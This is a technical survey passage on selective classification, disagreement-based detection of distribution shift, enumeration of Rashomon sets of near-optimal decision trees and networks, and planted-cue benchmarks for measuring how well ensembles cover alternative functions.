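When no function fits the data perfectly, one can measure how much the fit suffers. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, define the disbelief index of an input x as

D(x) = lowest training error with the label of x flipped − lowest training error

where both errors are shares of the original training examples, and "flipped" means that the function must give x the opposite label to the one the best-fitting function gives it. If the index is low, the class can fit the data almost as well with either label, so the learner should abstain. They proved that comparing the index with a threshold gives exactly the same result as checking whether all functions with a sufficiently low training error agree on x, as the guarantee of Gelbhart and El-Yaniv requires. One constrained fit thus replaces a check of infinitely many functions.

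The threshold for a guarantee at confidence 1 − δ is

4 √( 2 (v ln(2en/v) + ln(8/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of examples, e is about 2.718 and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce. For linear classifiers with eight inputs, v is 9. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 3.7. Since the index cannot exceed 1, the learner would have to abstain on everything. It would take about 370,000 examples to bring the threshold down to 0.1.

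In their experiments, El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore used the index only to rank inputs. They trained linear support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and gave the flipped example ten times the weight of all the training examples combined. To reduce noise, they repeated the calculation on 11 random resamples of the data and took the median. On five of six medical datasets, abstaining on the inputs with the lowest index gave fewer errors than abstaining on those closest to the boundary. On the sixth, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these results, because the machines only approximate the lowest training error. If the optimiser misses the best fit with the flipped label, the index can come out too high, making the label of x look more certain than it is.

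### Flipping a whole batch

Testing inputs one at a time takes a lot of computation for deep networks, because each input requires its own retraining. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train a network to disagree on a batch of new inputs. Their test, the Detectron, is meant to detect when a deployed classifier is receiving inputs unlike those it learned from. Lee and colleagues use similar training to build ensembles of useful alternatives, whereas the Detectron uses it only to measure how easily disagreement arises.

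The new network has to fit the original training data and label the batch differently from the deployed classifier. Each input in a batch of size b has a weight of 1/(b + 1), so disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. A second network then trains to disagree only on the inputs where the first still agreed with the deployed classifier, and so on, for up to five networks. Training stops early if accuracy on held-out familiar data falls by more than 5%. The result is the share of the batch on which at least one network disagrees with the deployed classifier.

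This share means little by itself, because a large network can learn to disagree on almost anything. Ginsberg and colleagues found that after too much training, the networks disagreed on nearly every input, whether or not the inputs had changed. They therefore run the same procedure on 100 batches of familiar inputs and raise an alarm only if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%. They also proved that if such a network is sufficiently more likely to disagree on held-out new inputs than on held-out familiar ones, there must be a covariate shift. The proof doesn't cover the practical test, which trains and measures on the same batch. Neither the proof nor the test guarantees anything about an individual input.

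The Detectron often detected shifts that disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble did not reveal. On images of tissue from different hospitals, it detected the shift in 97% of trials with batches of ten new images, compared with 10% for the ensemble. With batches of 50, the figures were 96% and 13%. The gap was smaller on a new set of photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, where the Detectron detected the shift in 83% of trials and the ensemble in 74%, again with batches of 50. On the tissue images, the ensemble members' probabilities contained much more information about the shift than their labels did. When Ginsberg and colleagues used the uncertainty in the ensemble's averaged probabilities instead of counting disagreements, it detected the shift in 82% of trials with batches of 50.

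### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to estimate how many mistakes a classifier will make on new, unlabeled data. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the two classifiers' disagreement rate on new inputs minus their disagreement rate on familiar inputs.

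If the critic were the true function, this discrepancy would be exactly the increase in the classifier's error from familiar to new data. The true function is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg look for a critic with as large a discrepancy as possible and assume that the true function's discrepancy is no larger. Under that assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + discrepancy + √( (s + 4t) ln(1/δ) / (2st) )

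where s and t are the numbers of familiar and new inputs in the samples, and the first two terms on the right are measured on those samples. Suppose that a classifier has an error of 5% on familiar data, and that the critic disagrees with it on 4% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 3%, so the bound is about 34%.

A critic that could compute any function would disagree with the network on every new input, and the bound would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics that take as input the features a deep network has learned, or its final outputs. This makes the bound informative, but the true function may no longer be among the allowed critics. Suppose a network has learned to classify cows and camels by background, and its features contain nothing else. Any critic that agrees with it on the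 training photographs must also label sand "camel" and grass "cow". If the new photographs all show cows in deserts, no such critic will disagree with the network, and the bound on its error will be close to zero even though it is wrong every time.

In experiments across many image datasets and training methods, the bound held in nearly every case, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few violations all involved one type of learned features. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the experiments are evidence of how often the assumption holds but don't prove that it will hold for the next dataset.

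The bound can also fail because of the optimisation. Finding the best critic is intractable, so Rosenfeld and Garg maximise a smoother substitute for the discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that existing substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that optimising them need not lead to the largest true discrepancy, even with unlimited data. A critic that doesn't reach the largest discrepancy makes the classifier look safer than it is, much as a failed retraining can make it look as if no network that fits the data would disagree on an input.

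## For which models can every near-optimal fit be listed?

Researchers can list every near-optimal model for a few simple model classes, most notably small decision trees. With a complete list, they can count how many of these models an ensemble contains and find the inputs on which the missing models disagree with it. For neural networks, they can list only the models that a search procedure has found.

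The set of near-optimal models is called the Rashomon set. For a class F, a loss L and a tolerance ε, it is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

where L* is the lowest loss of any model in F. If the loss is the training error, some model fits the data perfectly and the tolerance is zero, the Rashomon set is the version space. A positive tolerance also admits models that make slightly more errors than the best one, which is useful when the labels contain noise. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 wrote of a "Rashomon effect" when many different models explain the same data about equally well. In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

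### Searching all small decision trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about an input's features. The answers lead to a leaf, which gives the input's label. There are finitely many trees of limited depth, but far too many to check one by one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees for 20 yes-or-no features and at most four questions per input.

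Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first method that lists the complete Rashomon set for trees with few leaves. It scores each tree by

objective = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ sets the penalty for each leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest one. Because of the penalty, a tolerance of zero no longer gives the version space, since it excludes larger trees that fit the data equally well.

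Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has four leaves and misclassifies 16% of the examples. Its objective is 0.20, so with a tolerance of 10% the threshold is 0.22. TreeFARMS builds trees from the top down, and at each stage some leaves are final while others may still split. In the best case, the unfinished leaves lead to no errors, so the errors in the final leaves plus the penalty for the current leaves give a lower bound on the objective of any tree grown from this partial one. If a partial tree has five leaves and the final ones misclassify 15% of the examples, the bound is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is below the threshold, so the search continues.

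Examples with identical features but different labels can raise the bound. No tree can separate them, so every tree misclassifies at least the minority among them. If such examples in the unfinished leaves force errors on another 3% of the data, the bound rises to 0.23, which is above the threshold, so TreeFARMS discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

A search for the single best tree could discard much more. After finding the tree with an objective of 0.20, it could drop any partial tree with a bound of 0.21, because no completion could beat 0.20. But a completion might have an objective of 0.215, which is within the tolerance. TreeFARMS therefore first runs GOSDT, an existing program that finds the best tree, and calculates the threshold from that tree's objective. It then runs the search again, comparing each bound with the threshold instead of the best objective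 found. It also turns off two GOSDT shortcuts that are safe when looking for the best tree but could remove near-optimal ones.

The resulting set can be too large to store tree by tree. However, the training error can take only about as many values as there are training examples, so many subtrees have the same objective. TreeFARMS groups subtrees that handle the same examples with the same objective, and for each question it stores pairs of groups instead of pairs of subtrees. If one group holds 1,000 left subtrees and another 2,000 right subtrees, one stored pair represents two million trees. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, Xin and colleagues found about 10^12 trees with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%. A set of that size may not fit in memory, but their method can still draw trees from it uniformly at random.

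There are more trees than distinct functions. In the cow and camel example, a tree for the AND rule can split first on the animal's shape or first on the background, and both trees give the same answer on every input. The share of trees that an ensemble contains is therefore only a rough guide to the share of functions it covers.

### Ordered lists and faster, incomplete ones

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance in advance, and a poor choice can produce billions of trees or hardly any. If the user stops it early, the trees found so far may not include the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with SORTD, which lists trees in order of their objective, best first. Whenever the user stops it, the trees already listed are the best in the class.

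SORTD finds the best tree first, then computes the others only as needed. For a given first question, a tree's objective is the sum of the objectives of its left and right subtrees. Suppose the two best left subtrees have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees have objectives of 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination has an objective of 0.20. Replacing the right subtree with its runner-up gives 0.42, and replacing the left gives 0.50. SORTD outputs the tree with 0.42 next and keeps the other in a queue to compare with later combinations.

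SORTD also saves time on the bottom two levels of each tree. It counts how often each pair of features occurs together among positive and negative examples, then uses those counts to calculate the errors of all the small subtrees there without repeatedly splitting the data. Arslan and colleagues tested it on 30 datasets, with sets of between 10 and a million trees and a time limit of 300 seconds. SORTD produced the same complete sets as TreeFARMS up to 100 times faster. Its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features and the depth of the trees.

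PRAXIS, the method of Heile and colleagues, is faster but does not guarantee a complete list. For each possible question, it uses a fast heuristic to complete the tree on both sides, and discards the question if the completed tree's objective is above the threshold. TreeFARMS discards a question only if its bounds prove that no completion can meet the threshold. If the threshold is 0.22, the heuristic's completion has an objective of 0.225 and the best completion has 0.215, PRAXIS discards the question and misses a tree that belongs to the set. It recovers some of the missed trees by repeating the search. When it finds a better subtree on one side, it allows a higher objective on the other.

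Every tree that PRAXIS keeps meets the given threshold, so its only possible error is to leave out trees that also meet it. In return, its run time per tree in the set grows only polynomially with the number of features and the depth. The table gives run times for trees of depth five, with λ = 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. Each method had up to 90 hours and 200 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Examples | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
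|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

On 22 datasets for which Heile and colleagues had a complete list, PRAXIS recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the trees on average. They could not measure this share on Higgs, because no exact method finished. The missing trees start with questions after which the heuristic completes the tree badly, so PRAXIS could miss a whole family of similar trees. Starting with a looser threshold or a stronger heuristic recovers more of them but takes longer.

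A complete list covers only the class of models that the user chose. TreeFARMS, SORTD and PRAXIS accept only yes-or-no features, so the user has to turn a number such as age into questions such as "under 30?" and "under 50?". The class then excludes a tree that splits at 37. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents the first exact method designed to use every possible cut-off without this step. On a bicycle rental dataset with 279 possible cut-offs, it took 23 minutes, compared with 24 hours for SORTD. On a credit dataset with about 175,000 possible cut-offs, the exact version exceeded its limit of 100 hours or 128 GB of memory, while an approximate version took about a minute.

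Heile and colleagues also added cut-offs gradually on eight datasets and tracked how the Rashomon set changed. The trees usually included most of the relevant features early. The number of examples on which trees in the set disagreed took longer to level off. With only a few cut-offs, a complete list can therefore make the disagreement region look smaller than it is.

### How much of the set ordinary training finds

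Xin and colleagues used the complete Rashomon set to test how well several methods sample it. On Monk2, a small artificial benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10^8 trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, BART, a Bayesian method that draws trees at random and favours those that fit well, found 488 distinct trees. Even if all 488 were in the Rashomon set, they would be only about one in 200,000 of its members.

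The other three methods, random forests, CART and GOSDT, trained trees on many different subsets of the data. Random forests also vary the features that each tree can use, and CART picks the best-looking question at each step without looking ahead. These three methods found about 20,000 distinct trees. Across the datasets in the comparison, most of the trees from all four methods were not in the Rashomon set because their objectives were above the threshold.

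Later comparisons had similar results. Heile and colleagues retrained PRAXIS's own heuristic on random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) for as long as PRAXIS had run. On four large datasets, this found none or a small fraction of the estimated Rashomon set. For trees that predict numbers, Arslan and colleagues compared SORTD with repeated training on random samples. In one minute, repeated training found orders of magnitude fewer near-optimal trees than SORTD, even when each run used an exact method to find the best tree for its sample.

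This is strong evidence that resampling the data and retraining gives poor coverage of the trees in the set, but it doesn't settle whether disagreement coverage is also poor. A few hundred trees could still differ on most of the disagreement region, just as the AND and OR rules differ on every unseen pattern of cues. A small part of the set can also be enough for other purposes, such as ranking features. Arslan and colleagues ranked features by how much leaving each one out worsened the trees' objectives. On 26 of 29 datasets, the top five features from the 100 best trees closely matched those from the 10,000 best. However, those 100 trees came from SORTD's ordered search, so the result does not show that 100 trees from ordinary training would do as well.

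### Describing a region instead of a list

Models with continuous weights have infinitely many near-optimal settings, so they can't all be listed, but a formula can sometimes describe the region they occupy, called the Rashomon set. A generalized additive model adds a separate contribution from each feature, such as one for a patient's age and another for blood pressure. When such a model predicts a number and the loss is squared error, the Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid in the space of weights, as *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) explains.

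For classification there is no exact formula. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, divide each feature into fixed ranges and give each range a weight. The loss is then convex, which means that a weighted average of two near-optimal models is also near-optimal, so the Rashomon set forms a single region without holes. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately quadratic, and the models within a threshold θ satisfy

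½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L*

where H measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the weights can change a great deal there without harming the fit. Zhong and colleagues start from this ellipsoid and adjust it to make it as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set. This took between 300 and 1,100 seconds on three datasets.

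They also trained models on many bootstrap resamples, drew an ellipsoid around the resulting weights and scaled it to the same volume as their own. More of the bootstrap ellipsoid's points lay outside the true Rashomon set than their own ellipsoid's did, because the bootstrapped models were often too similar to show the set's shape. They left Bayesian sampling out of the comparison because it took at least six hours to produce enough samples.

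A dataset of intensive care patients shows how much the models in such a region can differ. The best-fitting model had a sudden drop at one value of a measure of lung function. Of 10,000 models that Zhong and colleagues drew from their ellipsoid, 7,012 had the same drop, but some of the others had a jump upward instead. Only about 0.01% of the data lay in the range where the drop occurred, so the models' predictions there hardly affected the fit.

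### Which part of a neural network's set each method reaches

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so one ellipsoid cannot describe all the near-optimal networks. Exact search is also impractical, because even fitting a small network can be computationally hard. Researchers therefore work with an empirical Rashomon set, a finite group of models used in place of the full set, as in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026). They usually train or sample a pool of networks and keep those whose loss is within a tolerance of the lowest loss in the pool. The empirical set misses any function that this procedure never produces, even if many near-optimal networks compute it.

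The simplest procedure is to vary the random seed, as in a deep ensemble. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets and kept the networks whose held-out accuracy was close to the best in the pool.

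Varying the initial weights often gave smaller empirical sets whose members disagreed more. Varying the order of the examples or the dropout tended to give larger sets whose members mostly agreed, so the size of an empirical set is a poor measure of its variety. Apicella and colleagues checked that 100 networks were enough for a fairly stable estimate of the share that are near-optimal, but this check doesn't cover near-optimal networks that their training procedure rarely produces.

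Leaving dropout on after training a single network can also generate models without retraining, because each random choice of units to switch off gives a slightly different model. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) explores the near-optimal models this way, 20 to 5,000 times faster than other methods. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) chooses dropout because it takes much less computation than repeated retraining or perturbing a network's weights. But all the models come from one trained network, so if that network has learned to recognise the background and nothing about the animal, switching off some of its units will not produce an animal classifier.

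Freezing most of the network lets one describe part of the set more completely. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes. A bird classifier, for instance, might compare part of a photograph with a typical wing. The last layer weighs these similarities to choose a label. When everything before that layer is fixed, finding its weights is a convex problem, so an ellipsoid can approximate the set of near-optimal weights, as it does for additive models.

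Donnelly and colleagues also let each prototype count only as evidence for its own class. For a network with 200 classes, this reduces the memory needed to describe the ellipsoid by a factor of 40,000. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in each of 18 combinations of dataset and network. A user can then check whether any model in the ellipsoid does not use a given prototype, such as one that depends on the background. If every model uses it, the prototype is essential given the other frozen prototypes, but a network with different prototypes might not need it.

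*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows changes deeper in the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people can name, such as stripes or paws, and then uses them to predict the label. Feng and colleagues train ten such models together. The models share a frozen pretrained network, but each has its own small trainable modules inside it and its own output layers. The training objective rewards accuracy and penalizes models for making similar concept predictions. They call the resulting handful of dissimilar, near-optimal models a Rashomon slice.

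They compared the slice with models from other methods, keeping only those within the same tolerance of a reference model. For each model, they identified the ten concepts that most influenced its predictions, then counted the different concepts across models. On a dataset of animal photographs, dropout gave 19 concepts, only nine more than a single model. An ensemble whose members shared their concept predictions and differed only in the final classifier gave 33, independent training from different seeds gave 43, and the slice gave 59.

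Part of this advantage arises because Feng and colleagues trained their models to differ in their concepts. Still, at least 16 of the 59 concepts were not among the most influential for any independently trained network, even though accurate models can rely on them. Without a complete list of near-optimal networks, the comparison cannot show how many other concepts both groups missed.

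## How can coverage be measured when the full set is unknown?

Researchers who cannot list every network that fits the data can still test an ensemble against a short list of known functions. They train the ensemble on data in which each of several known cues predicts every label. They then test it on data in which the cues predict different labels, and record which cue each member follows.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a general procedure. Each image has K cues, such as colour, shape and size, and each cue has L possible values, numbered 1 to L. In every training image, all the cues have the same number, and that number is the label. The test images include all L^K combinations. In an illustration with three values per cue, a small blue triangle has value 1 for size, 2 for shape and 3 for colour, so the network's answer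 shows which cue it used.

Each cue's score is the share of all combinations on which the network's output matches that cue's number. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L each for shape and size, the same as guessing. No network can score 100% for two cues, because the two cues' numbers differ on some images.

### Datasets with planted cues

Several standard datasets join or recolour existing images, which makes the cues easy to recombine. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) joins handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to CIFAR-10 photographs. One class consists of zeros joined to cars, and the other of ones joined to trucks. A network's prediction for a zero joined to a truck then shows whether it uses the digit or the photograph. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the photographs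 with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. It also includes a dataset of coloured digits. In training, each digit has its own colour, so that every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange, while in testing the colours are random.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) uses images made of four tiles: an MNIST digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each tile shows one of two classes, and all four tiles predict the label in training. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses 32 coloured patches per image, each of which predicts the label in training.

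Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew exactly how simple each cue was. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number is a cue. The simplest cue is positive in one class and negative in the other, so one threshold separates the classes. For a more complex cue, the classes alternate across five bands of the number line, so separating them takes four thresholds.

Lee and colleagues instead removed examples from existing datasets. Waterbirds contains pictures of waterbirds, mostly on water, and landbirds, mostly on land. The researchers removed the exceptions so that the background predicts every training label, and did the same with a dataset of faces and one of sentence pairs. The altered datasets look more like ordinary data than tiled digits do, but they may also contain cues that nobody has labelled.

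### Which cue does a member use?

Shah and colleagues measure how much a network relies on a cue by its randomised accuracy. They replace the cue in each test input with the same part of another input drawn at random, leave the label and everything else unchanged, and measure the network's accuracy. Suppose each input contains a digit and a photograph, and the two classes are equally common. If a network uses only the digit, its accuracy falls to 50% when they randomise the digit and stays the same when they randomise the photograph. They also compare the network's raw scores before and after randomising, because a cue can shift a score without changing the predicted class.

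Randomising one cue at a time can be misleading when there are more than two. Suppose a network takes a majority vote of three cues. Randomising any one of them leaves accuracy at 100%, because the other two outvote it, so the network would appear to use none of them. Randomising two at once lowers accuracy to 75%, since the vote is wrong only when both random cues point to the wrong label. Teney and colleagues therefore use four test sets, each with all but one tile randomised. A network that reads a single tile does well on one test set and scores about 50% on the other three.

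### Scoring the ensemble

Function coverage here is the number of planted cues that at least one member follows. The researcher must choose a threshold for "follows", such as giving the cue's answer on at least 90% of the inputs where the cues conflict. Disagreement coverage is the share of these inputs on which members differ, and it requires no labels. *GEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating the hypotheses that language models propose, uses a similar idea. It treats two hypotheses that fit the observations as different if their predictions differ on some unseen input, and as more diverse if their predictions differ on more such inputs.

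Suppose there are four cues, A, B, C and D, each with two possible values, and an ensemble of ten members, eight of which follow A and two of which follow B. The ensemble covers two of the four cues, so function coverage is 50%. The cues can form 16 patterns of values, and the training data contains two of them, which leaves 14 unseen. The members disagree whenever A and B differ, which happens in 8 of the 14 unseen patterns, so disagreement coverage is 57%. In the other six, A and B match but C or D points to the other label, so the members' agreement is false: they agree only because none of them follows C or D.

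Both figures would be the same if five members followed each cue. The average disagreement between pairs of members would rise, because 25 of the 45 pairs would follow different cues instead of 16. An ensemble can therefore become more diverse by this measure without covering anything new. The split still matters to a user who looks only at the averaged output. When eight members follow A and all ten are fully confident, the average gives A's answer a probability of 80% wherever A and B differ, and the user may overlook the two members that follow B.

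The percentages also depend on what the researcher counts. A test set that draws every cue at random includes the two training patterns, on which all members should agree. An ensemble that disagrees on 57% of the other 14 patterns disagrees on only 50% of all 16. The effect is larger with two cues, because half of the test images then show training patterns, so even a perfect pair of members would differ on only half of the images. Function coverage is relative to the planted list, which contains only the four single-cue rules out of the 2^14 = 16,384 rules that fit the training patterns.

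### Can the network learn each cue, and does each member fit?

An ensemble may have no member that follows a cue because the network cannot learn that cue. Teney and colleagues checked this by training the same small network on collages in which only one tile predicted the label. Its accuracy on new images was 99.7% for the digit, 89.7% for the house number, 77.4% for the clothing and 68.7% for the photograph. A member that scores 62% on the photograph test is nearly two thirds of the way from guessing (50%) to the best this network achieved, although 62% looks poor by itself.

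These limits also affect which functions belong on the list. A network that reads only the photograph is wrong on about 31% of new collages of the training kind, while one that reads only the digit is almost always right. The two can be distinguished with ordinary held-out data, so they are equally good alternatives only if "fitting the data" means fitting the training examples. The alternatives are closer to equal in the paired images of Shah and colleagues, because one image network classified the cars and trucks alone with 95.4% accuracy.

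Scimeca and colleagues (2021) test whether a planted function is available by training a network on all combinations of cue values, labelled by the cue in question. If the network fits those data, it computes a function that also fits the ensemble's training data, and an ensemble with no such member has missed that function.

Ensemble members must also fit the training data for their differences to count as coverage. In *HypoSpace*, Chen and colleagues score language models separately on the share of proposals that fit the observations, the share that are not repeats, and the share of the complete list of valid hypotheses that the proposals recover. Scoring fit separately from recovery prevents invalid proposals from being counted as coverage.

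In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of 100 networks on images with four planted cues and assigned each member to the cue on which it was most accurate. In one ensemble trained to disagree, 86 members were assigned to colour, 11 to scale, two to shape and one to orientation. By that rule function coverage is complete, but the members' average validation accuracy on the original kind of data was only 82%, compared with 100% for ordinary training. Some of the members assigned to the rarer cues may not fit the data at all.

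### Members that mix cues

Assigning each member to its best cue also hides members that combine cues. The majority-vote network described above scores 75% on each of its three cues, so chance differences in the test set would decide which cue it is assigned to. Reporting each member's scores on all the cues avoids this problem.

Lin and colleagues give an example in which the accuracy of the whole ensemble is equally uninformative. Two networks classify camels, cows and dogs. Both use the animal's shape, but the first also uses the background and the second also uses the fur. For a dog with camel-coloured fur standing on grass, the first network scores "dog" at 0.4 and "cow" at 0.6, while the second scores "dog" at 0.4 and "camel" at 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average is 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others, so the ensemble is right. High ensemble accuracy when the cues conflict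 therefore does not show that any member follows the intended cue alone.

Mixtures are harder to avoid in realistic images. A widely used test gives a picture the shape of one object and the texture of another, and records which one a network names. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that one cue often leaks into the other or hides it. In one image, elephant texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. The usual score also depends only on the ratio of shape to texture answers, so a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The first network hardly uses either cue, and counting it as a shape classifier would overstate function coverage.

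A network may also detect a cue without using it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that shape can remain encoded in a network's intermediate layers even when texture determines the answer. Such a network does not cover the shape rule, because coverage depends on what an ensemble's members output.

### Disagreement without different cues

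Ensemble members can disagree even though they all use the same cue. Suppose five networks rely entirely on colour to choose between two labels, and the test digits are grey. If each network's answer is effectively random, at least two will differ on nearly all of the digits. Their disagreement is a useful sign that the digits are unfamiliar, but the networks would still agree on a digit in the wrong colour. Measuring which cues an ensemble covers requires test inputs that contain a recognisable value of every cue. In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks to disagree on digits joined to clothes that were neither coats nor dresses, but tested them on digits joined to coats and dresses.

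Lee and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two networks rely on the same cue but give opposite outputs on every new input. If there are only two planted cues, each with two values, reversing A's answer gives B's answer whenever the cues conflict, so the test cannot distinguish a reversed A from B. With four cues it can, because the reversed A matches B on only 8 of the 14 unseen patterns.

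Accuracy on test inputs like the training data cannot replace these measurements. All the planted cues still agree on those inputs, so an ensemble that follows one cue can be as accurate as an ensemble that covers all of them. Calibration, which requires that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, cannot replace them for the same reason. Networks in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) often had high accuracy when the cues matched but failed both when the cues conflicted and when one was suppressed.

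### Recent benchmarks with more cues

With two planted cues, an ensemble that follows at least one can only have a function coverage of 50% or 100%, so longer lists of cues are more informative. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) notes that even datasets built to contain several spurious features have only a few. Its example is UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object both help predict whether a car is urban or country.

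Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, adds four features to CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each image therefore has five cues, including the animal itself. A program draws the added features, so Alavi can test every photograph with all 16 combinations of matching and mismatched features. In training, each added feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a network that uses only the tint gets 5% of the training images wrong. If the four features vary independently, about 19% of the training images contain at least one mismatch. To use this benchmark for functions that fit the data perfectly, a researcher would have to make every added feature match the label in all the training images.

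*Bad Genius* (2026) plants five cues in tasks where AI agents look for evidence in documents. The cues are the document's filename, its depth in the folders, its search rank, the position of the relevant record and the file format. Each block of 32 tasks covers all 2^5 combinations of cue values for one of the two documents that contain the evidence. For any one cue, both documents have the favourable value in 24 of the 32 tasks, so here too the cues are helpful but imperfect.

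### Cues that nobody planted

Networks may also use cues that are not on the planted list, which the coverage scores do not count. In a 2021 experiment, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity each predicted every label. The networks classified new faces of this kind perfectly, but their reliance on the three cues was too weak to explain that accuracy, which suggests that they also used a cue nobody had labelled.

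A researcher can look for unlisted cues by comparing inputs that have the same values for all the planted cues. A network that detects the planted cues correctly and uses nothing else gives all these inputs the same answer, so if its answers vary, it either detects a planted cue incorrectly or uses an unlisted one. But this check fails if the unlisted cue always changes together with a planted one. For example, if every camel photograph has both sand and a brighter sky, and the test images also keep the two together, a network that uses the sky's brightness gives the same answers as one that uses the sand.

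## How different are the functions that independent training finds?

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The ensemble can therefore cover the version space only to the extent that different seeds lead to different functions.

### Where the variety comes from

The training loss measures how badly a network fits the training data. If we treat the loss as a height above each possible setting of the weights, we get the loss landscape. Training starts at a random point in this landscape and takes small steps downhill. The landscape has many low regions, and which one a run reaches depends on where it starts. The order of the examples also matters, because each step uses only a small batch of them, and different batches give slightly different downhill directions.

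Two networks with different weights may still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the output. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies from 64% to 90%. Networks trained from different seeds had almost perpendicular weights, and their predictions differed too. Snapshots from a single run gave much more similar predictions.

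Fort and colleagues also looked for other functions around a trained network by taking random steps away from its weights, switching off units at random, and drawing new weights from a distribution fitted to the last steps of training. Some of these variants had quite different weights, but their predictions stayed close to those of the original network. They then tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions of independently trained networks was two and a half times that between random variants of one network, and eleven times that for the least varied kind of variant. House numbers belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so these differences need not mean that the networks use different cues.

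The regions of low loss are not completely separate. A straight line between the weights of two trained networks passes through high loss, but earlier researchers found a curved path of low loss between every pair they tried. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that the predictions changed along it while accuracy stayed fairly constant. So between any two ensemble members there are other networks that fit about equally well but compute different functions, and the ensemble contains none of them.

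Fort and colleagues also varied the initial weights and the order of the examples separately. Both produced variety, but the initial weights produced more, which agrees with what Apicella and colleagues found for Rashomon sets. The order mattered more at higher learning rates, where each step is larger. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) point out in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that weight decay and early stopping, which people usually tune to improve a single network, may make the ensemble's members more alike.

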